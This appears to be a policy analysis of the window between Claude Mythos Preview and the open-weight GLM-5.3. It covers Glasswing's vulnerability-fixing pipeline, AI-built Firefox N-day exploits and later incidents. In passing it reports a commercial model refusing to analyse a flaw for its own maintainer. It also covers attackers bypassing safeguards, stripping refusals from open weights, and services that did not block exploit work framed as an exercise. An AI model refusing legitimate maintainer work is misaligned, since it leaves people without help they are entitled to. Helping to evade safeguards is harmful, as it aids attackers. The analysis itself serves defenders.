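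In biology, DNA synthesis screening is the closest parallel to software security. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check customers' requests for dangerous sequences, and they can update that software. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four such programs after their developers had patched them to recognise sequences redesigned by AI. Two exceeded the standard in US guidelines without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two. Horvitz still sees an urgent need for other methods as AI design improves.

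A few months could be enough for updates like these, but they help only if suppliers use them. Getting every supplier to do so is slower and political. The US government's first screening guidelines, issued in 2010, were voluntary. In 2024 the government told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, and in May 2025 a new administration ordered that policy rewritten.

A short lag still postpones the danger and gives defenders time to finish work they have already begun. OpenAI is trying to speed up that work by giving vetted biodefence developers access to its biology model, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. But the lag would have to be two to three times as long as it is now to cover the full development of a new vaccine, even at the record pace of 2020.

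## How much preparation time does the gap give?

The first defenders to get access to Claude Mythos Preview had 143 days before anyone could download an open-weight model nearly as good at developing exploits. Most organisations had less time, and some had none, because preparation time depends on who can use a model as well as when it appears.

### When the window opens and closes

The window runs from when defenders can use a capability in their own work until attackers can use it without anyone being able to refuse their requests, watch them or ban them. While a laboratory keeps a finished model to itself, the window hasn't opened unless its staff use the model to find flaws in other people's software.

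Defenders have less time to prepare when access to the best closed models is slow or narrow, because many start late or never get them. Safeguards can also delay legitimate users. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3*, an article from a German site for IT professionals, mentions a commercial model that refused to analyse a flaw in an open-source program for the program's own maintainer.

Attackers can also close the window early by stealing a closed model's weights or, until the developer notices, by getting around its safeguards.

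Other delays add to the preparation time. Once the weights are public, an attacker still has to remove the model's refusals, find hardware, connect the model to hacking tools and learn to use it well. Criminals who already make money with older methods may take months to change them.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft among the Project Glasswing partners who could use Mythos Preview from 7 April 2026. GLM-5.3's weights appeared on Hugging Face 143 days later, on 28 August, according to KIberblick. Two weeks of that gap, about a tenth, came from Z.ai's choice to test the model with partners before publishing the weights.

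The table shows how the window changes with other dates. Three of its rows are invented cases.

| Defenders start | Attackers start | Window |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April: Glasswing partners get Mythos Preview | 28 August: Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | 143 days |
| 23 April: OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 28 August | 127 days |
| 1 June: a company gains trusted access (invented) | 28 August | 88 days |
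| 28 August: a company without earlier access downloads GLM-5.3 | 28 August | None |
| 7 April | 14 August: Z.ai offers GLM-5.3 on its own service | 129 days |
| 7 April | 28 November: criminals take three months to adopt GLM-5.3 (invented) | 235 days |
| 7 April | 23 April: attackers bypass GPT-5.5's safeguards on its release day (invented) | 16 days |

For defenders outside Glasswing, GPT-5.5 was an imperfect substitute for Mythos Preview, because it was weaker at developing exploits and its safeguards blocked some security work. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models most capable of hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

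The 16-day case is extreme because it assumes that attackers could reliably bypass the safeguards and keep their accounts. But it shows that if access controls fail, it hardly matters when an open-weight model catches up.

The window's end date also depends on the capability. Chmura notes that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3, whose weights came out in late July, completed it once in ten runs. The window for this attack therefore lasted under four months, if we count an open-weight model that succeeds much less reliably than Mythos Preview. For the longer attacks that GLM-5.3 mostly failed, the window was still open at the end of August.

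Defenders may have had less than the full 143 days to prepare. The security writer Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, complained that the US government's withdrawal of Mythos in June denied defenders the best available model just as a capable open-weight one appeared. If Glasswing partners lost access too, the days they went without it should be subtracted from the total.

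Chmura estimated in April that other developers would probably have comparable capabilities within three to twelve months. GLM-5.3 arrived towards the early end of that range. Anthropic had said that securing critical infrastructure might take years, so even its first partners could expect to finish only part of the work.

### Hardware, running costs and skill

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and its uncompressed weights take up 1,508 gigabytes. Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each weight less precisely. KIberblick lists a 217-gigabyte quantised version that loses a lot of quality, and a medium 467-gigabyte version that just fits on an Apple desktop costing a little over €10,000. Saxe says GLM-5.2, built on the same base model, runs on eight H200s, Nvidia chips for data centres. These requirements exclude many casual users, but an organised criminal group could meet them.

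Installing the model is easier than paying for the hardware. Z.ai's download page for *GLM-5.3* gives two commands that install the software and start the model. Getting useful attacks out of it takes more skill, but one expert can build a harness and sell it to others. Saxe expects a black market in private access to open-weight models, like the existing ones in malware and stolen passwords. Its customers would need neither the hardware nor the skill to set up the model.

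KIberblick argues that the release helped attackers less than the headlines suggested, since anyone with the hardware to run the model could already have paid $20 for access to a commercial one. But it acknowledges that nobody can ban the user of a self-hosted model, and to a criminal that may be worth far more than the machine costs.

The cost of running a model is a weak barrier to attacks on widely used software. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of computing each. The model worked from security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet delivered to users. A thousand dollars would be a lot to spend on robbing one person, but the same exploit might work against everyone running that version of Firefox.

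The cost of hacking with AI will probably fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance drops by a factor of five to ten each year. If the price of hacking fell at the same rate, which the study didn't measure, a $1,000 attack would cost $100 to $200 a year later.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that even models running on a single gaming graphics card, priced under $2,500, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, from July 2025, scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' index, one point more than OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. It scored lower than o1 on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, 71% against 75%. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

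Those tests mostly measured knowledge, reasoning and users' preferences, and the delay may be much longer for the extended work that hacking requires. At a conference run by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman forecast that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would fit on one gaming card in late 2027, about 18 months after GLM-5.2's release, and he called this forecast conservative. Closed models had reached GLM-5.2's level of hacking ability by February 2026, so the total delay would be more than a year and a half. Even GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller model that Z.ai released in August, has 320 billion parameters, which would take up 160 gigabytes at half a byte each, five times the card's memory.

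Hardware requirements therefore add little preparation time against well-funded attackers. They may add more than a year against someone with a gaming computer, unless that person can buy access to a model from a black-market host.

### Why leaders get new capabilities first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a model of why a window exists and why it closes. It describes a trained AI system's performance as

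p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on computing for training, f_h converts money into calculations, and f_a converts calculations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better training methods improve f_a, with two results:

- **Access effect:** reaching a fixed level of performance costs less each year.
- **Performance effect:** a fixed budget buys better performance each year.

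Training a system to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The lower cost let people without a research budget train such a system, and let those who could still spend $1,000 train a more accurate one.

If a dangerous capability appears above some level of performance, the companies with the largest budgets reach it first. After further improvements, a company with a moderate budget can reach it, and eventually an individual can. By then the companies that reached it first have better systems, which they could use for defence.

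The model gets the order right for the hacking capabilities of 2026, but it is less accurate about how long catching up takes. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, which compounds to tenfold in about 1.3 years. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute would need more than 15 months to catch up, but the lag in 2026 was roughly half that or less.

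Pilz and colleagues initially assume that everyone trains their own systems and benefits equally from better methods. In practice, followers can copy the leaders' methods or use distillation. If distillation cut the compute needed by another factor of three, the 15 months would shrink to about eight.

Publishing weights also changes the order in which groups get a capability. In the basic model, individuals get it only when they can afford to train a system with it. But individuals could download GLM-5.3 on the same day as companies and governments. Pilz and colleagues discuss this exception, along with theft of the weights.

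They also doubt that a lead always helps defenders. A very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. A lead also disappears if performance reaches a ceiling, where better models no longer do the task noticeably better. Defenders could then run more copies than attackers, but only if they had more computing power.

### Adaptation buffers

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from those aimed at a fixed capability. A government can track the few companies able to train the world's best model, because training it always takes enormous resources. But it can't track everyone able to build a model good enough to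 help a novice attack a power grid, because such a model gets cheaper to build every year.

Toner compares this to a world in which each nuclear weapon needed less uranium than the last. Inspectors would at first watch enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, notes that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

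The adaptation buffer starts before the preparation window, once people can clearly forecast a capability, even if no defender can use it yet. Better forecasts can therefore lengthen the buffer as much as later releases can. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* for reducing the harm a capability does at a given level of spread, because limiting the spread gets harder as more developers appear.

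This matters to the many organisations that had no access to Mythos Preview. Their preparation window was short or absent, but from 7 April they had warning of what was coming. Many useful steps don't need AI. A hospital could replace old equipment, separate its networks and rehearse working without its computers. Toner's suggestions include training the operators of critical infrastructure and planning for recovery from large attacks. But a warning doesn't reveal which unknown flaws a program contains, and finding those in bulk is what defenders most need the model for.

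The idea is also useful in biology, where defences take longest to build. Toner thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens began in 2025, when OpenAI reported that its systems were close to that ability. Counting from then gives defenders much more time than the four or five months between closed and open-weight models. The extra time helps only if governments act on a forecast, and they may be reluctant to pay for protection against something that hasn't happened.

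Toner admits that a buffer may be too short, especially if several dangers arrive together. It could also end without warning if someone finds a technique that makes models already available much better at hacking. GLM-5.3 shows how this might happen, because its gains over GLM-5.2 came only from post-training, and GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June. Another team with enough skill, data and computing power might have made similar gains in private, and defenders would have had no release date to count from.

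### A level of skill that is already enough

Saxe objects that the distance to the frontier is the wrong thing to watch. Many criminals need only a model that is good enough for their work and that nobody monitors. Saxe argues that GLM-5.2 met both conditions in June, two months before GLM-5.3.

A criminal who used a closed model had to keep opening fake accounts and talk the model into helping. Even when that worked, the developer's records could later expose the criminal's methods and targets. A private copy of GLM-5.2 removes this risk, which Saxe thinks had kept many attackers from using AI agents seriously.

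Finding unknown software flaws is only a small part of most computer crime. Saxe describes an economy of scams against individuals, ransomware against organisations and espionage by states, with no single task as the bottleneck. A moderately capable model can speed up many of the tasks, from writing malicious programs to keeping up a false friendship with a fraud victim for months.

On this view, the window that mattered lasted almost seven months, from Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to June 2026. Saxe dates the arrival of models that can work independently on long tasks to that release. Any defender who could pay for Opus 4.5 could use it throughout. This window had closed long before the window that began with Mythos Preview.

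Saxe relies partly on early users' praise for GLM-5.2, which CAISI's tests of exploit development don't support. The argument still holds if GLM-5.2 only matches Opus 4.5, a lower level that AISI found it had reached. The prediction that criminals would adopt the model quickly is less secure. A reader replied that DeepSeek V4 was already powerful but hadn't become popular with criminals, perhaps because large models are hard to run and hosting companies monitor their customers.

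The more useful measure depends on the defender. The lead is valuable to a browser developer with the newest closed model, who can find and fix flaws that an attacker's weaker model would miss. A small business that runs software with well-known flaws gains little from it. Once a freely available model can break into the business's network, a better closed model protects it only if somebody uses that model on its behalf.

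### What a few months are worth

Progress has sped up, so a lag of the same length now separates much more different models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled human's working time, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. The difference that a lag makes is

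factor = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. The table compares the newer pace with doubling every six months, which is slightly faster than the 2019–2025 pace.

| Lag | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |
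| 4.7 months (Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3's weights) | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| 6.5 months | 2.1 times | 3.5 times |

The best public models in November could complete tasks of up to 27 hours. Open-weight models would manage about 12.5 hours if they were four months behind on the same tasks, and under 8 hours if they were six and a half months behind.

These factors are more reliable than the hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with more uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would put the four-month factor between 2.0 and 2.4, but the time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might also change the doubling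 time.

Epoch AI's general index also shows faster progress. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. Four months of progress therefore amounts to almost 5 points at the newer pace and 2 at the older one.

METR's tasks are mostly ordinary software work, and a model that can handle tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily do twice the damage. Faster progress helps defenders who always have the newest closed model, because a four-month lead now puts them as far ahead as a lead of almost seven months would at the slower pace. But it leaves an organisation that needs a year to replace its software worse off, because at the current pace the time horizon of the models available to attackers would grow about tenfold in that year.

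## What have defenders done with the time?

Defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. By 2 November 2026, almost seven months after the head start began, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source maintainers, who had released fixes for 629. Large companies probably did better with their own products, but few have published figures.

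### Project Glasswing

The first members of Glasswing were mostly large US technology companies. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks among them. Anthropic also gave Claude Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members were to use the model for defence, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry.

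On 2 June, Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations, based in over 15 countries, would join Project Glasswing once they met the company's security requirements. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic looked for organisations whose code many others rely on. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

By 22 May, the original partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

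Many of these flaws would not be enough for an attack on their own. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) notes that some of the Firefox bugs it covers would help only an attacker who had already taken over the isolated part of the browser that displays web pages. Fixing them still matters because attackers often need to combine several flaws.

Outsiders can't check the figure of 10,000 because companies normally keep a flaw secret until users have had time to install the fix. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier (2026) complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it, and found it strange that almost none of the flaws had fixes.

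### From a finding to a fix

The public record is much better for open-source software. Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and publishes a running count of the results. For each flaw it reports or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the flaw's full description. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but it would no longer match the description if Anthropic later changed the text.

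Anthropic (2026) gives the following figures, as of 2 November, for everything that Mythos Preview and other Claude models had found in the previous year.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| A Claude model identifies a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviews it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirms that it is real | 6,009 |
| The project's maintainers receive a report | 5,087 |
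| The maintainers reply | 3,635 |
| The maintainers release a fix | 629 |
| Users install the fix | No figure |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for all its findings. The other 1,862 went through one of six security firms, which reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write the report.

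The firms had reviewed only 17% of the possible flaws, and Anthropic says this human work limits the whole process. Reporting also lags behind review. The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports by that route. Some of the difference is flaws that someone had already reported, but Anthropic says it has many confirmed bugs it hasn't had the capacity to report.

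The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, which suggests that most of the rest are real too. However, that figure includes bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Mythos Preview overrates severity. As of May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that it rated high or critical. They judged 91% of them to be real, but only 62% to be as serious as the model had claimed.

Maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws reported to them. In May, Anthropic said high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks on average to patch. The programme was only six weeks old at that point, so the average can include only bugs that had already been patched and leaves out the slower ones.

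The pace of fixes since then is less encouraging. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists 1,596 flaws reported in 281 projects and 97 known fixes as of 22 May. Over the next 164 days, Claude models identified about 90 new possible flaws a day, while maintainers released 532 more fixes, about three a day. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the 4,458 reported flaws still unfixed in November. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since many of the reports were only weeks old.

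The security company VulnCheck is much more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, with just 15 added since early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 counts the findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, while 629 counts every reported flaw that now has a fix, even if the maintainers never replied. The broader count was 421 when Garrity (2026) reviewed the data for VulnCheck in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, so maintainers kept fixing flaws after that.

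The ledger also lists some 1,650 duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as repeats of Anthropic's own findings. They are therefore no evidence that outsiders had found the same flaws, although VulnCheck treats them as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic had already reported many of the duplicates, which wasted some maintainers' time. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its products in the same article, but KIberblick found that the individual numbers VulnCheck quotes are correct.

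### Too few people to check and repair

People fix flaws much faster when they are responsible for the code they are checking. In May, Anthropic reported that businesses had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Security, a scanning tool that then used Claude Opus 4.7. That was more than 20 times as many as open-source maintainers had fixed by then using Mythos Preview, a stronger model. Anthropic attributes the difference to the businesses repairing their own code, while open-source projects usually rely on volunteers. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

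The bottleneck is therefore the time of people who can confirm a flaw, fix it and check that the fix doesn't break anything else. Many Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview to write patches, which makes the fixing faster. But open-source maintainers still have to decide whether to accept each patch, and by May some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time.

In October, Anthropic introduced a free scanner for open-source projects whose maintainers request it. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Maintainers can now choose to receive findings sooner, unchecked, and check them themselves. Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted them, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds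 Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The November count of these reports was lower (3,225) because Anthropic had since removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings.

Curl, the data-transfer program, shows how much work this can create. By early November, its maintainers had published 34 of the reports they had received from Anthropic. They had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet judged the other nine. The 94.2% confirmation rate applies only to findings that a security firm has reviewed, and curl's results suggest that it is a poor guide to what maintainers will find in unchecked reports. KIberblick also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical severity, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

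Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, because its maintainers can't keep up with the number of reports from all sources. The maintainers can therefore no longer fix those flaws before attackers can read about them.

Checking more and reporting less may work better. KIberblick's small AI scanning project has reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Its staff verify every finding and include evidence that maintainers can reproduce. KIberblick has an interest in praising its own method, and an average of eight reports per project is easier to handle than a constant stream. Still, the share of its reported flaws that have been fixed is more than six times Anthropic's.

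### Who else got access

OpenAI gave more people access than Anthropic did. Through its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, it verifies security workers and then relaxes some of its models' restrictions for them. Neowin reported that in April OpenAI offered thousands of developers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version adapted for defence. On 7 May, OpenAI announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

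OpenAI recommended the ordinary GPT-5.5 for most verified users in the programme and kept the more permissive Cyber version for a smaller group, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber*. That group could use it to analyse malware or to test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. In June, OpenAI made the Cyber version even more permissive, and Axios reported that it beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

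Anthropic also began offering different levels of access. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, which gave ordinary companies a strong model, and kept Claude Mythos 5 for approved users. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate scheme for vetted security professionals into three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

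Most defenders were still outside these programmes. Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, while Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. The first group included few healthcare, power or water companies. Most countries had no member even after June, and a small firm that does not maintain widely used software had little chance of qualifying.

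Many of those left out benefit indirectly, because when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every hospital that installs the update gets the fix. A hospital usually can't repair the software it buys anyway. Volunteer maintainers have the strongest complaint, because they can repair their code but for months mostly received other people's findings instead of a model to work with.

Z.ai used this complaint to argue for publishing GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report its view that a few closed developers shouldn't control advanced defensive tools, and that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have them too. Z.ai also claims that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects before the company released the weights. That is about nine per project, compared with seven or eight in Anthropic's reports to maintainers.

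If Z.ai's figure is accurate, a model that costs less to use can do much of the same searching. But the figure covers only flaws found, and the projects became safer only if maintainers fixed them in time. Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing the weights. Maintainers took that long on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, so the delay left users no time to install the patch. Once the weights were public, attackers could use the same model to look for any remaining flaws.

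### When a fix helps attackers

Publishing a security fix can put users in more danger until they install it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) argues that flaws that are public but still present on many devices are in some ways more dangerous than undiscovered ones.

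Xiao and colleagues tested how quickly Claude models could turn Firefox fixes into attacks. Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits in about twelve hours, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. The first exploit was ready within an hour of the fix becoming public, 18 days before Mozilla delivered the corrected browser to users. In a second test, Mythos Preview built eight attacks from fixes for 21 Windows flaws, even though Microsoft doesn't publish Windows source code.

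Anthropic controlled access to Mythos Preview, so few attackers could have done the same. In October, an Epoch AI experiment showed that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could now do it too, building Firefox attacks for about $1,000 each. Ament and colleagues gave the model up to 48 hours to attack each of six Firefox releases, using only information that was public on the day of release. It succeeded against all six, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The resulting web page would have copied a file from the computer of anyone who opened it, even if they didn't click on anything. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) adds that the six releases, from 156.0 to 158.0.1, include every version current between 17 September and 26 October.

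The $1,000 figure excludes setup costs. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox tests, including early trials and work on a realistic test environment. It spent a similar amount on Chrome and failed to break in. The attacks on the latest Firefox releases also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, so the six successes were not entirely independent. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it, which should make similar attacks harder.

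Safeguards made no difference in these tests, because no service Epoch AI used to run GLM-5.3, including Z.ai's own, refused or blocked the work. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but it otherwise looked the same as a real attack.

Once a fix is public, how quickly users install it matters more than how early defenders found the flaw. If a defender finds a flaw months before anyone else but users take months to update, attackers may learn from the fix about a weakness they would otherwise have missed. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they can deliver them, and then to deliver them quickly. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which may still be too slow when an attack takes less than two days to build.

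Attackers are generally faster than the organisations they attack. Among the exploited flaws that the security company Rapid7 studied, 71% came under attack within a week of becoming public (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). High-severity flaws were exploited within three days on average (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*).

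Organisations take months to patch security flaws. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to be using. Organisations have most reason to patch these first, so others probably take longer. *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026) reports Verizon's finding that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the known exploited flaws detected in their systems, and that repairs were getting slower.

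In data from 1,293 firms, between 86% and 97% of unfixed critical and high-severity flaws were more than 90 days old (Zorz, 2026, *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*). Many firms therefore have old, serious flaws that a model could help an attacker find. This doesn't mean that most flaws take more than 90 days to fix, because the flaws that people never deal with build up in any backlog.

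Developers have traditionally had about 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes the details. From January 2027, Anthropic plans to allow 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers with similar models may soon find the flaw anyway. But if maintainers don't have time to meet it, more flaws will become public before they are fixed.

### What the head start bought

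Software that updates itself and belongs to a company with a large security team benefited most clearly. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in Firefox by the time attackers could download GLM-5.3. By late May, Palo Alto Networks had published a release with more than five times its usual number of patches, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

In November, OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber had found another 81 unknown vulnerabilities even in Firefox and suggested fixes to Mozilla, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some may be in code written since April, but the stronger model probably also found some that Mythos Preview had missed. A head start with one model therefore protects a program mainly against attackers whose models are no better.

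The 143-day window was too short for defenders to do much about software that people update by hand. At the pace Moody's measured, a fix had to be released by 2 June for half of organisations to have installed it by 28 August, when GLM-5.3's weights came out. By 22 May, the open-source maintainers working from Anthropic's reports had released 97 fixes. Nearly all the others came out after 2 June or had still not been released by November.

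More time would not have helped protect devices and software that nobody updates. Some devices are so old that their makers no longer issue fixes, and some open-source programs have no active maintainer to read a bug report. Industrial equipment is particularly hard to update because a factory or power station often can't stop for it. In October, Anthropic started a programme with 11 firms that protect such systems, according to *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026). The firms can use Claude to look for weaknesses, but if a device will never get a patch, its owner has to replace it or disconnect it from the internet.

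The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody has published how many of the 10,000 serious flaws from the first weeks now have fixes. Glasswing members such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own products without announcing them. If the members fixed most of those flaws, the open-source figures make the project look much less effective than it was. There are also no figures for how many computers have received the fixes.

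The number of attacks the project prevented is even harder to estimate. VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and found that attackers had exploited only two. It takes this as a sign that the flaws were of little use to attackers, but exploitation would also be low if the fixes had arrived in time. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know which flaws attackers would have found without Anthropic's reports, and how many the partners would have found with a public model and the same budget.

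## What harm has followed from capable open-weight models?

Nobody seems to have publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the three months since Z.ai published its weights. Criminals and spies have used older open-weight models, mainly DeepSeek's, to break into companies and governments. Public reports describe more attacks with closed models, mainly Claude, partly because a closed model's developer can see what its customers are doing.

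### The forecasts of April 2026

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, it predicted that abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview would soon spread, perhaps to people who wouldn't use them safely. It said the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". The warning is hard to test because it gives no date or measure of severity.

Two commentators were more definite. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026), Rob Wiblin called Mythos Preview the first AI model that would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought it would cause chaos by giving attackers unknown flaws to exploit in essentially all the world's software.

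Wiblin and Mowshowitz were both writing about Mythos Preview itself, when defenders had barely begun to use it. GLM-5.3 arrived 143 days after the first defenders got access to Mythos Preview, and by then Mozilla and others had fixed many flaws, so a quiet autumn would not prove either of them wrong. It would still count somewhat against them, because attackers with GLM-5.3 had plenty left to exploit in September. Open-source maintainers had fixed few of the flaws reported to them, and most organisations take months to install fixes.

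### An open-weight Mythos

On 6 October, 39 days after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Nathan Lambert argued in the newsletter Interconnects that the alarm had been mistaken. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that was supposed to make Mythos Preview so dangerous, yet there was little public evidence that much had changed. He added that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights.

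Lambert's "fine" included a clear increase in security incidents, though he expected it to look like an acceleration of what was already happening rather than a step change. He also pointed out that people who warned about open weights had made a testable prediction, that current models would cripple computer systems and cause a new kind of harm.

*GLM-5.3*, an article on the Donweb blog, agrees that no one had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, but notes that an attack can happen without anyone linking it to a particular model. Lambert had said that he had much to learn about cybersecurity and that the true answer would take years.

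A wave of serious flaws and reported hacks followed Lambert's post, and by the end of the month he was nervous about his argument as a result. He still largely stood by it in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), but conceded that he should have defined "fine" and that some people in AI safety had been reasonable to predict a period of instability. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works with software. He thought the chaos had so far affected only those who run large digital products, though that could change.

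The remaining disagreement is mostly about size. An expensive acceleration, as Lambert describes it, might also be what Anthropic meant by severe fallout.

### Black October

Security experts called October 2026 "Black October" because companies and governments disclosed so many serious flaws and incidents. The most prominent were two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026) reports that the flaws were a decade old and that researchers found them with the help of AI models. On 21 October, CISA, the US agency that protects civilian government networks, had not yet seen anyone exploit them. Five days later it listed them as under active attack and gave federal agencies until 29 October to fix their systems.

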